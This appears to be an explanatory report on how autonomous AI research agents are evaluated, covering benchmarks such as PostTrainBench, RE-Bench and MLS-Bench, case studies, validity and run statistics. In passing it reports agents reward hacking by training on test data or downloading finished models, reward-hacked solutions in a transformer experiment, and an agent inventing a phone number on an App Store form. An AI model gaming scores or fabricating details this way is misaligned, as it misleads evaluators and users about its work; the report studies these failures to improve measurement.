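# Evaluating autonomous AI research agents: standardised benchmarks and log-based case studies

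## What AI research agents are and how they are tested

An AI research agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line and a web browser, to do scientific research with limited human input. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it chooses its next action during at least one stage of a project, which excludes systems that a person prompts at every step. The clearest public evidence concerns agents that do research on AI itself, where outsiders can inspect the code, data and experiments. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide that research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results.

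Evaluators measure what these agents can do mainly through benchmarks and case studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way for every agent. A case study closely examines one or a few long projects. People judge each project largely from the output and the log, which records the agent's instructions, visible reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final product.

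These measurements matter because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and companies have begun to report early signs of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point to a June 2026 Anthropic post on self-improvement, which cites the rising success rate of the company's model Claude in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by another language model. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably explained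 most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot retrace the estimate. It still changed forecasts, and a week later, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reported a strong shift towards expecting full automation of AI research soon. METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the well-known fast forecast *AI 2027*, has called the benchmark behind this measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable systems. METR's own staff are less comfortable, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

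Automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the Robot Scientist programme of the 2000s, which joined hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in a single loop for yeast genomics, and to AutoML, the automatic selection of machine-learning algorithms and their settings. Both had a built-in check on results. Among the first benchmarks for language-model research agents, MLAgentBench (2024) consisted of 13 machine-learning experiments to improve, and MLE-bench of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. The original "AI Scientist" system of 2024 generated hypotheses, ran experiments from a template and wrote whole manuscripts, which an automated reviewer scored. The developers of its successor sent three manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference; one passed the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it by prior agreement. *Toward Generalist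 Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes later suites as putting more weight on long engineering work and on difficulty calibrated against people.

### One run, step by step

A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from instructions to final submission. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of one run. The benchmark tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text-predicting model into a useful assistant. In this run, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had to raise Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Gemma-3-4B is a small open model from Google.

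Along with the instructions, the agent received the base model, internet access, ten hours, and one H100, a data-centre GPU that rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour. It received no starter code or training data. The rules forbade it to train on the test's data, alter the evaluation code or fine-tune any model other than the one provided.

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and calls it in a loop. On each turn, the scaffold sends the model the current context, runs any tool call in the reply (such as a command, file edit or web search), and adds the result to the context for the next turn. When the context grows too long, the scaffold compresses it.

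In its first eleven turns the agent wrote a seven-item task list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the untrained model on 20 problems, none of which it solved. The agent then searched the web for a dataset of coding exercises and wrote a training script, which included a filter to discard any example containing a function name from HumanEval. The first training job used 203,178 examples and was only 38% done when the command timed out after nearly six hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time training finished. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs this file because it handles images as well as text, downloaded it, and found that the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, and the agent copied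 that model into the submission folder. The whole run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and cost $4.62 in model fees.

After the agent stops, the evaluators run the submitted model on the target test, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs or labels behaviour) checks for cheating. If the judge finds any, the run gets the untrained model's score. Some agents in the study trained on the test set, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Evaluators call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Contamination is the wider problem of an agent having access to the answer, through its own training data or the web.

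Other evaluations use a similar setup with different budgets. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), AIRS-Bench allows 24 hours on a newer H200 GPU and scales each score between the worst result any agent obtained and the best published result. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days and $3,000 in model fees.

The result also depends on elicitation, which is evaluators' efforts to get an agent's best performance through scaffold, prompts, budget and help. When Rank and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it averaged about 20% across the benchmark in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, barely above the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% either way. Elicitation also includes small interventions. According to a note beside the GPT-5.5 entry on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone prompted the agent to carry on each time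 it stopped early. Strictly, a score applies only to a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget.

### Research engineering and open-ended research

The evaluators set the goal of the HumanEval run, so the agent didn't have to decide what was worth investigating. After each change, a script returned a number that showed whether the change had helped. A program that scores submissions automatically is called a verifier. Work that a verifier can score is mostly research engineering, which means improving a known metric or reproducing a known result. CORE-Bench and RE-Bench both test this kind of work. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce published studies from their code and data. RE-Bench has seven engineering problems and a human baseline, meaning the results that skilled people reached on the same tasks under stated limits.

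Open-ended research includes decisions made before there is a score to improve, and after that score turns out to be the wrong one. These include choosing hypotheses, deciding what would count as evidence, and recognising when an approach has failed and the work should start over. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot reach these decisions by hill-climbing, which means improving a score in repeated small steps. For example, one of their research questions required a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers. A verifier could score a finished detector on a given dataset, but it could not determine which datasets make a convincing test, or whether four failed ideas are grounds for concluding that no such detector exists.

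Agents do better on work that is easy to check than on work that is harder to check. In the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, agents take on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Similarly, in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training likely explains the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it needs a way to recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found its evidence of faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI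 cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

It is less clear how much the distinction matters for forecasts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on optimising well-specified targets. If optimisation drives most progress, benchmarks of research engineering already cover most of what a forecaster needs, and agents' weak judgment about hypotheses would slow progress less than it seems. Some tasks also have features of both kinds of work. MLS-Bench tasks call for new methods, as open-ended research does, but the agent may edit only a narrow part of an existing system and a verifier scores the result.

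### What a score stands for

Evaluators use benchmarks such as HumanEval to learn about an underlying ability, called the construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that it captures that ability. In one result from Rank and colleagues, an agent post-trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The agent clearly did better at tuning a model for one narrow test, but the comparison has poor construct validity as a measure of post-training in general, because the agent had a single target while Google's engineers were building an all-purpose assistant.

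*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies two narrower terms from classical measurement theory to agents. Internal validity is how far a score reflects ability on the intended task. It fails, for example, when an agent is supposed to reproduce a figure by running the original scripts but copies the answer from a text file. External validity is how far a result holds for other tasks, settings or agents. Project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs checked by automated tests, so a pass is a poor guide to performance in real maintenance work.

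Whether a problem affects internal or external validity can depend on what the evaluator claims. Suppose a tight compute limit stops an agent halfway through a task. If the evaluator claims that the score shows what the agent can do in general, the score is wrong, and the problem is one of internal validity. If the evaluator claims only that it shows what this agent can do with this budget, the score is right, and whether the result would hold with a larger budget is a question of external validity.

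### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Benchmarks and case studies cover parts of a wider range of evaluation methods. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges these methods in five levels, from cheap and automatic to laborious and close to real use. The examples and weaknesses below follow the essay version of the paper, which has the same title.

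| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn questions and answers | MMLU and GPQA, both multiple-choice exams | People rarely use models this way, and top models score near the ceiling |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard | Short exchanges only |
| Outcome-only agent benchmarks | SWE-bench, WebArena | Records whether the agent finished the task, not how |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time-horizon tasks | Predefined tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment |
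| Open-world evaluations | An agent publishing an app in Apple's App Store | Hard to reproduce, and too few runs to rank agents |

They use "open-world evaluation" to mean a case study of a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. They classify evaluations by five features, none of which is decisive alone: whether the setting is real or a sandbox, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may intervene when the agent hits an incidental obstacle, and whether the conclusions come from reading logs or from an average score.

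The boundary between benchmarks and case studies is therefore blurred. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, at a cost of roughly $20,000, ran in a sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues still class it as an open-world evaluation because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark of professional work designed for experts to grade by hand, which brings it close to a case study. But most reported results come from a variant graded by a language model, which works like an ordinary outcome-only benchmark. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) is one of the hybrids built for research tasks. Experts took real scientific papers, hid them from the agents, and turned each paper's findings into weighted criteria for grading the agents' open-ended reports. None of the seven research agents tested under the same protocol came close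 to reliably rediscovering the papers' findings.

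## Choosing between a benchmark and a case study

The choice of method depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to claim. To show that one agent is better than another, the evaluator needs to give both the same tasks, budget and scoring rule, and run them enough times that luck is unlikely to explain the gap. A claim about how often agents succeed requires a stated population of tasks, a fair sample from it, and a count of every attempt, including failures.

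One success is enough to show that an agent can now do a task, as long as the agent did the work and the evaluator reports any help. Explaining why agents fail requires logs, and readers who know the task well enough to tell a bad decision from bad luck. A few runs can reveal a cause of failure, but they are too few to establish how common that cause is.

A single run can show that an agent is able to do a task, but not how often it would succeed or whether another model would do better. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, write a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. This showed that an agent can get through Apple's process with very little help. The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number to fill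 in Apple's form, which the successful outcome alone would not have revealed.

### Why a benchmark score can be too high or too low

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They think scores can be too high mainly because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. A benchmark is a ready-made collection of such tasks, and some software platforms, such as Harbor, are used for both evaluation and training. Even if developers keep the test tasks out of training, they may train on very similar ones, and the score then partly reflects familiarity. Optimising for a score can also make a model less useful. Always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical exams, but a doctor using the model needs to know when it is unsure.

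Benchmarks also leave out much of the complexity of real work. Their designers write complete instructions, install the software and isolate the environment so that every agent meets the same conditions. Outside a benchmark, instructions are often vague and other people's systems behave unexpectedly. In the App Store task, writing code was a small part of the work. The agent also had to handle signing certificates, a privacy policy hosted at a public address, and Apple's compliance forms.

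If practice on benchmark-like tasks makes an agent better at those tasks, its score is correct for them but can overstate its ability on other tasks, which is a problem of external validity. Researchers have to measure the size of the overstatement case by case. On CORE-Bench it seems to be small in at least one respect. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that leading agents also scored near the ceiling on papers from fields such as physics and engineering, which the original benchmark did not cover.

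Scores can be too low because benchmark runs have to be cheap. A designer who needs hundreds of runs can't spend $20,000 on each, as Anthropic did on its C compiler, or even the $1,000 that the App Store run cost. An agent that could do the job may also score low because it gets stuck on a small obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), a limit on the number of requests, or a button it can't click.

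In a case study, a person can step in when the agent gets stuck. The App Store run needed five interventions, four of which were unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple's rules required some of these, and a crash in the scaffold caused another. The fifth was needed because the agent couldn't find login details the team had already supplied. In an unattended benchmark, all five problems would have counted against the agent unless the designers had found ways around them in advance. But nobody can give this sort of help across hundreds of tasks every time a new model comes out.

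The upward and downward errors may not cancel. One model may gain points from having trained on similar tasks, while another loses points because its scaffold handles web pages badly. How much an error matters also depends on the claim. An obstacle that stops two agents equally often may not change their ranking, but it makes both success rates too low.

### What a case study gives up

A case study in a real setting is hard to repeat. Websites change and human reviewers differ, so two teams running nominally the same evaluation can get results that aren't comparable. An agent with web access may succeed because it is good at that kind of task or because it found a solution to that particular task online. Solutions also accumulate, so a newer agent may do better on the same task partly because it can find write-ups that didn't exist when the older agent tried.

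Ranking agents with case studies is even harder. Most case studies involve one run or a handful, and two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend using case studies to find out what an agent can do, but advise against using them to compare agents.

Human help makes an agent's success harder to interpret. In March 2026, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and produced reward-hacked solutions. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, and its network carried out multi-step computations it had not been trained on. The guided run is good evidence that an expert and an agent can do this together,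 but the unguided failures are stronger evidence about autonomous research.

People can disagree about success even when the agent works alone. The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote could compile the Linux kernel, a very large and demanding program, but the code it produced was less efficient than that of GCC, the standard compiler, with optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts were impressed that months of expert engineering had been done in days, while critics thought no competent engineer would ship the compiler. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the dispute arose partly because the experiment had no clearly stated target. The experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for long periods on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they produce software fit for use.

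Finally, no one reads the logs completely. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and automated readers miss things too. This matters less when the finding is that an agent did something, because anyone can check the relevant entry, such as the invented phone number in the App Store log. A claim that an agent never cheated is only as reliable as the search for cheating, and the team didn't notice the phone number until a later review. A verifier avoids this problem by checking only the submission.

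Kapoor and colleagues accept these losses because they think standardisation is partly why benchmarks measure the most advanced abilities poorly. That is a good argument when the question is what agents can do at their best, but it doesn't help a reader who needs a success rate or a ranking.

### What shared tasks make possible

The statistician David Donoho has called the culture of shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning. When tasks and scoring rules are public, researchers who have never met can try different methods, compare their scores and find each other's mistakes.

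Agents' logs can help correct a benchmark, as they recently did for CORE-Bench. At the benchmark's hardest level, the agent gets no setup instructions beyond a README file. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic who had no part in designing the benchmark, submitted a scaffold that scored close to 100% after he corrected a few grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then searched agents' logs for further faults. They fixed or removed the faulty tasks, added new ones, and released a corrected version with 39 tasks, along with code, data and logs.

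Running the same tasks in different scaffolds also helped separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 51% of the corrected tasks in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 95% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Someone who had watched GPT-5.4 struggle with one long project in CORE-Agent could easily have blamed the model rather than the scaffold.

Even a good benchmark stops ranking agents by ability once their scores approach the maximum. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next-best agents solved 38. Nadgir and colleagues found that the benchmark could still distinguish agents by cost and by how consistently they solved the same task. Those differences matter when choosing an agent, but they do not show which one can handle harder work.

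### How much a few runs can show

Suppose an agent fails in all n independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If every run succeeds instead, the same reasoning gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs | Highest plausible success rate if all fail | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed |
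|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

The two rejections in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues rule out only success rates above 78%. Before the runs, the team's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a "weak accept" or better. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against that forecast. The study provides stronger evidence about how the agents failed, which the low marks and the logs document in detail.

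It takes many runs to support the claim that agents cannot do a task. An agent must fail 59 times in a row before the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate falls below 5%, and even then the result applies only to the scaffold and budget tested.

One success in one run gives a lower bound of 5% on the agent's success rate. This may be enough for an early warning, since an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts is useful to someone who can make twenty or more. But the bound holds only if the evaluator would have reported the run whatever its outcome. If a team makes ten attempts and publishes only the one that works, the lower bound falls to about 0.5%. A claim that an agent can do a task should therefore include the number of attempts.

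Comparing agents requires far more data. If one agent succeeds 40% of the time and another succeeds 60% of the time, a single run of each will put the better agent ahead only 36% of the time, and the two will tie 48% of the time. With five runs each, the worse agent will still have more successes 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time.

To plan a proper comparison, evaluators choose a significance level, usually 5%, and a power, usually 80%. Power is the chance that the test detects a gap that really exists. A standard approximation for the number of runs per agent is

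n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level (two-sided) and 80% power. For success rates of 40% and 60%, this is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 runs for each agent. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so telling 40% from 50% takes about 385 runs each. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a calculator based on this kind of approximation. It also offers a simulation for agents that take the same tasks. Shared tasks usually reduce the number needed, because a hard task lowers both scores together.

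Benchmark scores also depend partly on luck, even with hundreds of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be noise.

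*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for methods that improve an agent's scaffold automatically. The median improvement reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 5 independent runs of each method on the benchmark SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. For a gap of 1.2 points, the numbers rise to 33 and 181.

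### Repeated runs are not a sample of tasks

The formula for 94 runs doesn't specify which tasks to use. Ninety-four runs of one task measure an agent's success rate on that task, but not on research in general or even on similar tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves half the tasks in a field and never solves the other half, its success rate in the field is 50%, but an evaluator who repeats one task a thousand times will report either 0% or 100%.

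Real agents are fairly close to this example. In one scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. From the ten runs, they calculated that with five attempts at each task, the model would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). If each attempt at every task had a 34.4% chance of success, those figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The difference arises because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

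Pass@5 is closer to what the agent can achieve when someone can rerun it and recognise a good result, while Pass^5 matters to a user who needs the agent to work every time.

In the same experiment, another model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. These figures imply that its true success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 29 points. Even a perfect measurement of its success rate on one randomly chosen task would therefore typically miss the average by about that much, and running that task more times would not help.

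If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, running each one once reduces the typical error to about 1.9 points. Running each task ten times reduces it to 1.4, and further runs could not bring it below 1.3. Using the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.6.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of tasks, which repeated runs can measure to any desired precision. Generalised accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar tasks, so its margin of error has to account for which tasks the designers chose. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is too little data to show a difference in generalised accuracy.

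A common mistake is to count every run as an independent observation, so that 10 tasks with 50 runs each are treated as a sample of 500. This makes the margin of error too small. Treating questions that share a source as independent, such as several about the same passage of text, causes a similar problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on two popular benchmarks, grouping related questions in the calculation could make the margin of error more than three times as wide.

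Case studies are especially prone to this mistake because new tasks require so many resources. Kirgis and colleagues carried out five runs on only two research questions. The fifth run repeated one question with a different model and scaffold. This helped check whether the first setup had caused the failures, but it did not add a third question.

### What $40,000 buys

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 a run. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 in model fees for each research project, so the same sum would cover 13 projects. If an agent failed at all 13, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as 21%.

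The money pays for six projects per agent if it is split between two agents. Even if one agent succeeded four times and the other never did, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Running 94 projects with each agent would cost $564,000 in model fees.

Agents sometimes spend much less than their budget, but an evaluator can't count on this. The two main runs of the shadow evaluations used roughly 40% of their model budgets or less, and at that rate $40,000 would cover more than 30 projects. But the later run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

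Model fees are also only part of the cost. The agents used hundreds of hours of GPU time, and an expert needs days to review one paper carefully. Qualified readers may well be the scarcest resource for a case study. According to the team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. If reading time grew in proportion to the number of projects, 13 projects would take more than 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person.

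Cheap runs are useful only if they provide evidence about the claim. Thousands of short tasks can give a precise success rate for short tasks without showing whether an agent would notice on the third day of a project that its main idea had failed. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each claim.

| Claim | Where to start | What the evidence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A is better than agent B | Benchmark | The same tasks and budgets for both agents, many different tasks, and a margin of error smaller than the gap |
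| Agents succeed this often | Benchmark | A stated population of tasks, a fair sample of it, and a count of every attempt |
| This is now possible | Case study | One documented success, with the cost, the number of attempts and all human help |
| Agents cannot do this yet | Case studies first, then many more runs | Repeated failures on different tasks, with generous budgets and serious elicitation |
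| This is why they fail | Case study, or a benchmark with log analysis | Logs, expert readers, and a check with a second model or scaffold |

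## Building a benchmark of research tasks

METR released RE-Bench in late 2024 to compare agents with skilled people at research engineering. Each of its seven environments comes with a problem, computing equipment, a verifier, and starting code that works but could be much better. One problem is to make a fine-tuning program run faster without changing its results. Human experts worked on the same problems for up to eight hours. Building such a benchmark requires choosing tasks, setting limits and deciding how to score the work, and each choice affects what the final score means.

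### Where the tasks come from

RE-Bench is small because its builders designed the tasks by hand. Larger benchmarks reuse existing work. The 75 tasks in *MLE-bench* (2024) are past Kaggle competitions, so each came with a dataset, a metric and a record of how well the human entrants did. But the competition organisers had already decided what to predict and how to measure success, so the agent only has to do the engineering.

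Published papers contain a wider range of research decisions. In *EXP-Bench*, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at two leading conferences in 2024. They selected papers with many citations and an active code repository. A language model read each paper and picked out research questions, each with an outline of the method and the expected result. An agent then searched the paper's repository for the scripts that produced that result. The pipeline ran those scripts in a clean environment, and if the output didn't match the paper, the agent tried again. Finally, a person briefly checked each task against its source.

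The working scripts also supplied the answer key, a list of 12,737 design choices, implementation steps and conclusions that a judge can mark separately. Producing a detailed key this way takes little work, but the key describes only one way of doing each experiment, so an agent that designs a different and equally sound experiment may lose marks.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 140 research questions in 12 areas of machine learning, such as how to design a better optimiser. Every task includes at least three strong methods that people have already invented. The team accepted a task only if each of these methods performed as well when rebuilt inside the task as it did in its original publication. Without this check, a low score could mean that the setup prevents any good method from working.

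### What the agent may see and change

PostTrainBench, the benchmark used in the HumanEval run described earlier, gives agents internet access and almost complete freedom. This is close to how an engineer would work, but it makes the score hard to interpret, because an agent might do well by finding a good dataset, writing reliable code or choosing a clever training method.

Lyu and colleagues wanted to measure only how well agents invent methods, so they let agents edit only the component under study. In a task about optimisers, for example, the agent may change the learning-rate schedule, which is part of the method, but not the batch size or the number of passes through the data, because changing those would help any method. The evaluation program also counts the submitted model's parameters and rejects models above a limit, since a bigger model often scores higher whatever the method.

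The team made the editable part of the code just large enough to implement every established strong method for the problem. This prevents many shortcuts, but it may also exclude some good ideas, because an unusual method could require changes outside that part.

Builders also have to hide the answers. In EXP-Bench, the answers are in the papers and repositories, so Kon and colleagues removed files that would reveal them. An LLM judge then searched the logs for agents that had opened the paper, used Git to switch to other versions of the code, or made up data. The *Vals RSI Index* (2026) from Vals AI, which tests agents on four stages of building a language model, sets internet access by task. Agents work offline when they compress text or train a small model from scratch, but have unrestricted access when they post-train a larger model, a task that includes finding data.

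### Time and compute

A limit on computing time makes a benchmark affordable, but it also rules out some kinds of research. PostTrainBench pairs four small base models with seven tests, which gives 28 runs of up to ten hours each. Rank and colleagues put the GPU rental for the full set at up to $840. Running all of MLS-Bench takes about 705 hours on an H100, roughly five hours per task, and its 30-task "Lite" version takes 99 hours.

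Much larger projects are under construction. OpenRSI, a group building a benchmark of model development, has previewed a post-training task that needs 20,864 H100-hours per run. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, one run would cost between $52,000 and $63,000. Few evaluators could afford enough runs to tell whether a result reflects the agent's skill or luck.

Small experiments are a problem because some methods improve small models but don't help large ones. Lyu and colleagues shrank an experiment only if the existing methods still ranked in the same order as in the published full-size results. This is good evidence that the smaller experiment is a fair test of known methods, but a new method may still behave differently as models grow.

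A benchmark should also set separate time limits for the research and the final product. In the language-model task from Vals AI, agents have 24 hours to improve a training program. The evaluators then use the submitted program to train a model from scratch three times, for 30 minutes each, and report the median result. To score well, an agent therefore has to find a program that works quickly and repeatedly, and can't just leave one model to train all day.

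### The scoring rule

Seconds, error rates and test accuracy have no common unit. RE-Bench puts them on one scale with a normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

The starting solution scores 0, and the reference solution, a strong answer prepared by an expert, scores 1. Suppose a program takes 300 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution. An agent that cuts the time to 150 seconds scores (150 − 300) / (100 − 300) = 0.75. The formula also works when lower numbers are better, because both differences are then negative and their ratio is positive. A time of 80 seconds would score 1.1.

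The builder can also take the logarithm of each time before scoring, so that every halving of the time counts equally. The agent with 150 seconds then scores 0.63 instead of 0.75. Neither figure is more correct, but a published score is hard to interpret unless the builder states which scale it uses.

The starting solution can matter as much as the agent's work. PostTrainBench is a good example, because its average is the RE-Bench formula in another form. Rank and colleagues weight each of the seven tests by

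w = 1 / (official model's score − untrained model's score)

and divide by the sum of the weights. Multiplying an agent's gain on a test by this weight gives its normalised score on that test. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' official versions. Its normalised score was therefore (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36, which is also the plain average of its seven separate normalised scores.

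Those seven scores vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 on function calling but only 0.12 on competition mathematics. On GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, it scored 0.61, although the models it trained answered 25.5% of the questions correctly, about the 25% expected from guessing. The untrained models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required format, so much of the apparent progress in science could have come from learning the format.

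Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in the prompt, which raised their average to 18.1%. If this average counts as zero, Claude Opus 4.6's overall score falls from 0.36 to about 0.15. Benchmark builders should therefore try easy improvements before choosing which solution to score as zero.

MLS-Bench has a scoring rule designed for new methods. The worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy, the formula is

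score = ((agent − worst method) / (limit − worst method))^γ

where γ is the power that gives the best human method exactly 0.5. If the worst method has 60% accuracy and the best has 90%, γ is about 2.4. An agent with 75% accuracy is halfway between them but scores only 0.09, while one with 95% scores 0.72. The rule gives little credit for partly catching up with known methods.

Each MLS-Bench task also tests the same method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Lyu and colleagues combine the n scores with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. A method that works very well in two settings and badly in another can't get a high score this way. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40.

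Benchmark designers must also decide whether to give credit for partly correct work. In EXP-Bench, agents scored roughly 20–35% on individual aspects such as design and implementation, but the best success rate for complete experiments that ran was 0.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got 35.0% of the implementation steps right, and 33.2% of its tested code ran. Only 14.9% of its implementations were both appropriate and runnable, and 0.4% of its experiments passed when Kon and colleagues also required a correct design and conclusion.

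We would expect a steep fall when several uncertain steps all have to succeed. If four independent steps each had a 30% chance of success, all four would succeed 0.8% of the time. The partial scores help a developer find the weak step, and the complete score is closer to how often a researcher would get a usable experiment. All these results come from models that were current in early 2025, so they do not show what agents can do now.

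### Human baselines

A human baseline gives a score practical meaning only if people and agents work under comparable limits. The comparison also depends on what those limits are. In RE-Bench's 2024 results, agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had eight. According to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, the agents of that time stopped improving after about two hours, while the experts kept making progress.

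The likely reason is that speed helps most at the beginning. An agent can read unfamiliar code in minutes and try many standard improvements within the first hour. A person may need most of that hour to understand the problem, and scores zero until something beats the starting solution. Once the easy improvements are gone, progress depends more on working out why an experiment failed and changing the plan, and the experts were better at this.

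An evaluator can also divide an agent's eight hours into several short runs and keep the best result. If a short run has a 20% chance of finding a good solution, four runs have a 59% chance and sixteen have a 97% chance. This method benefits from chance differences between runs, but the agent can't build on what it learned in earlier runs, so it can't reach a solution that takes longer than one short run to develop. Anyone reporting that agents beat people should therefore state how much time the agent had and how it used that time.

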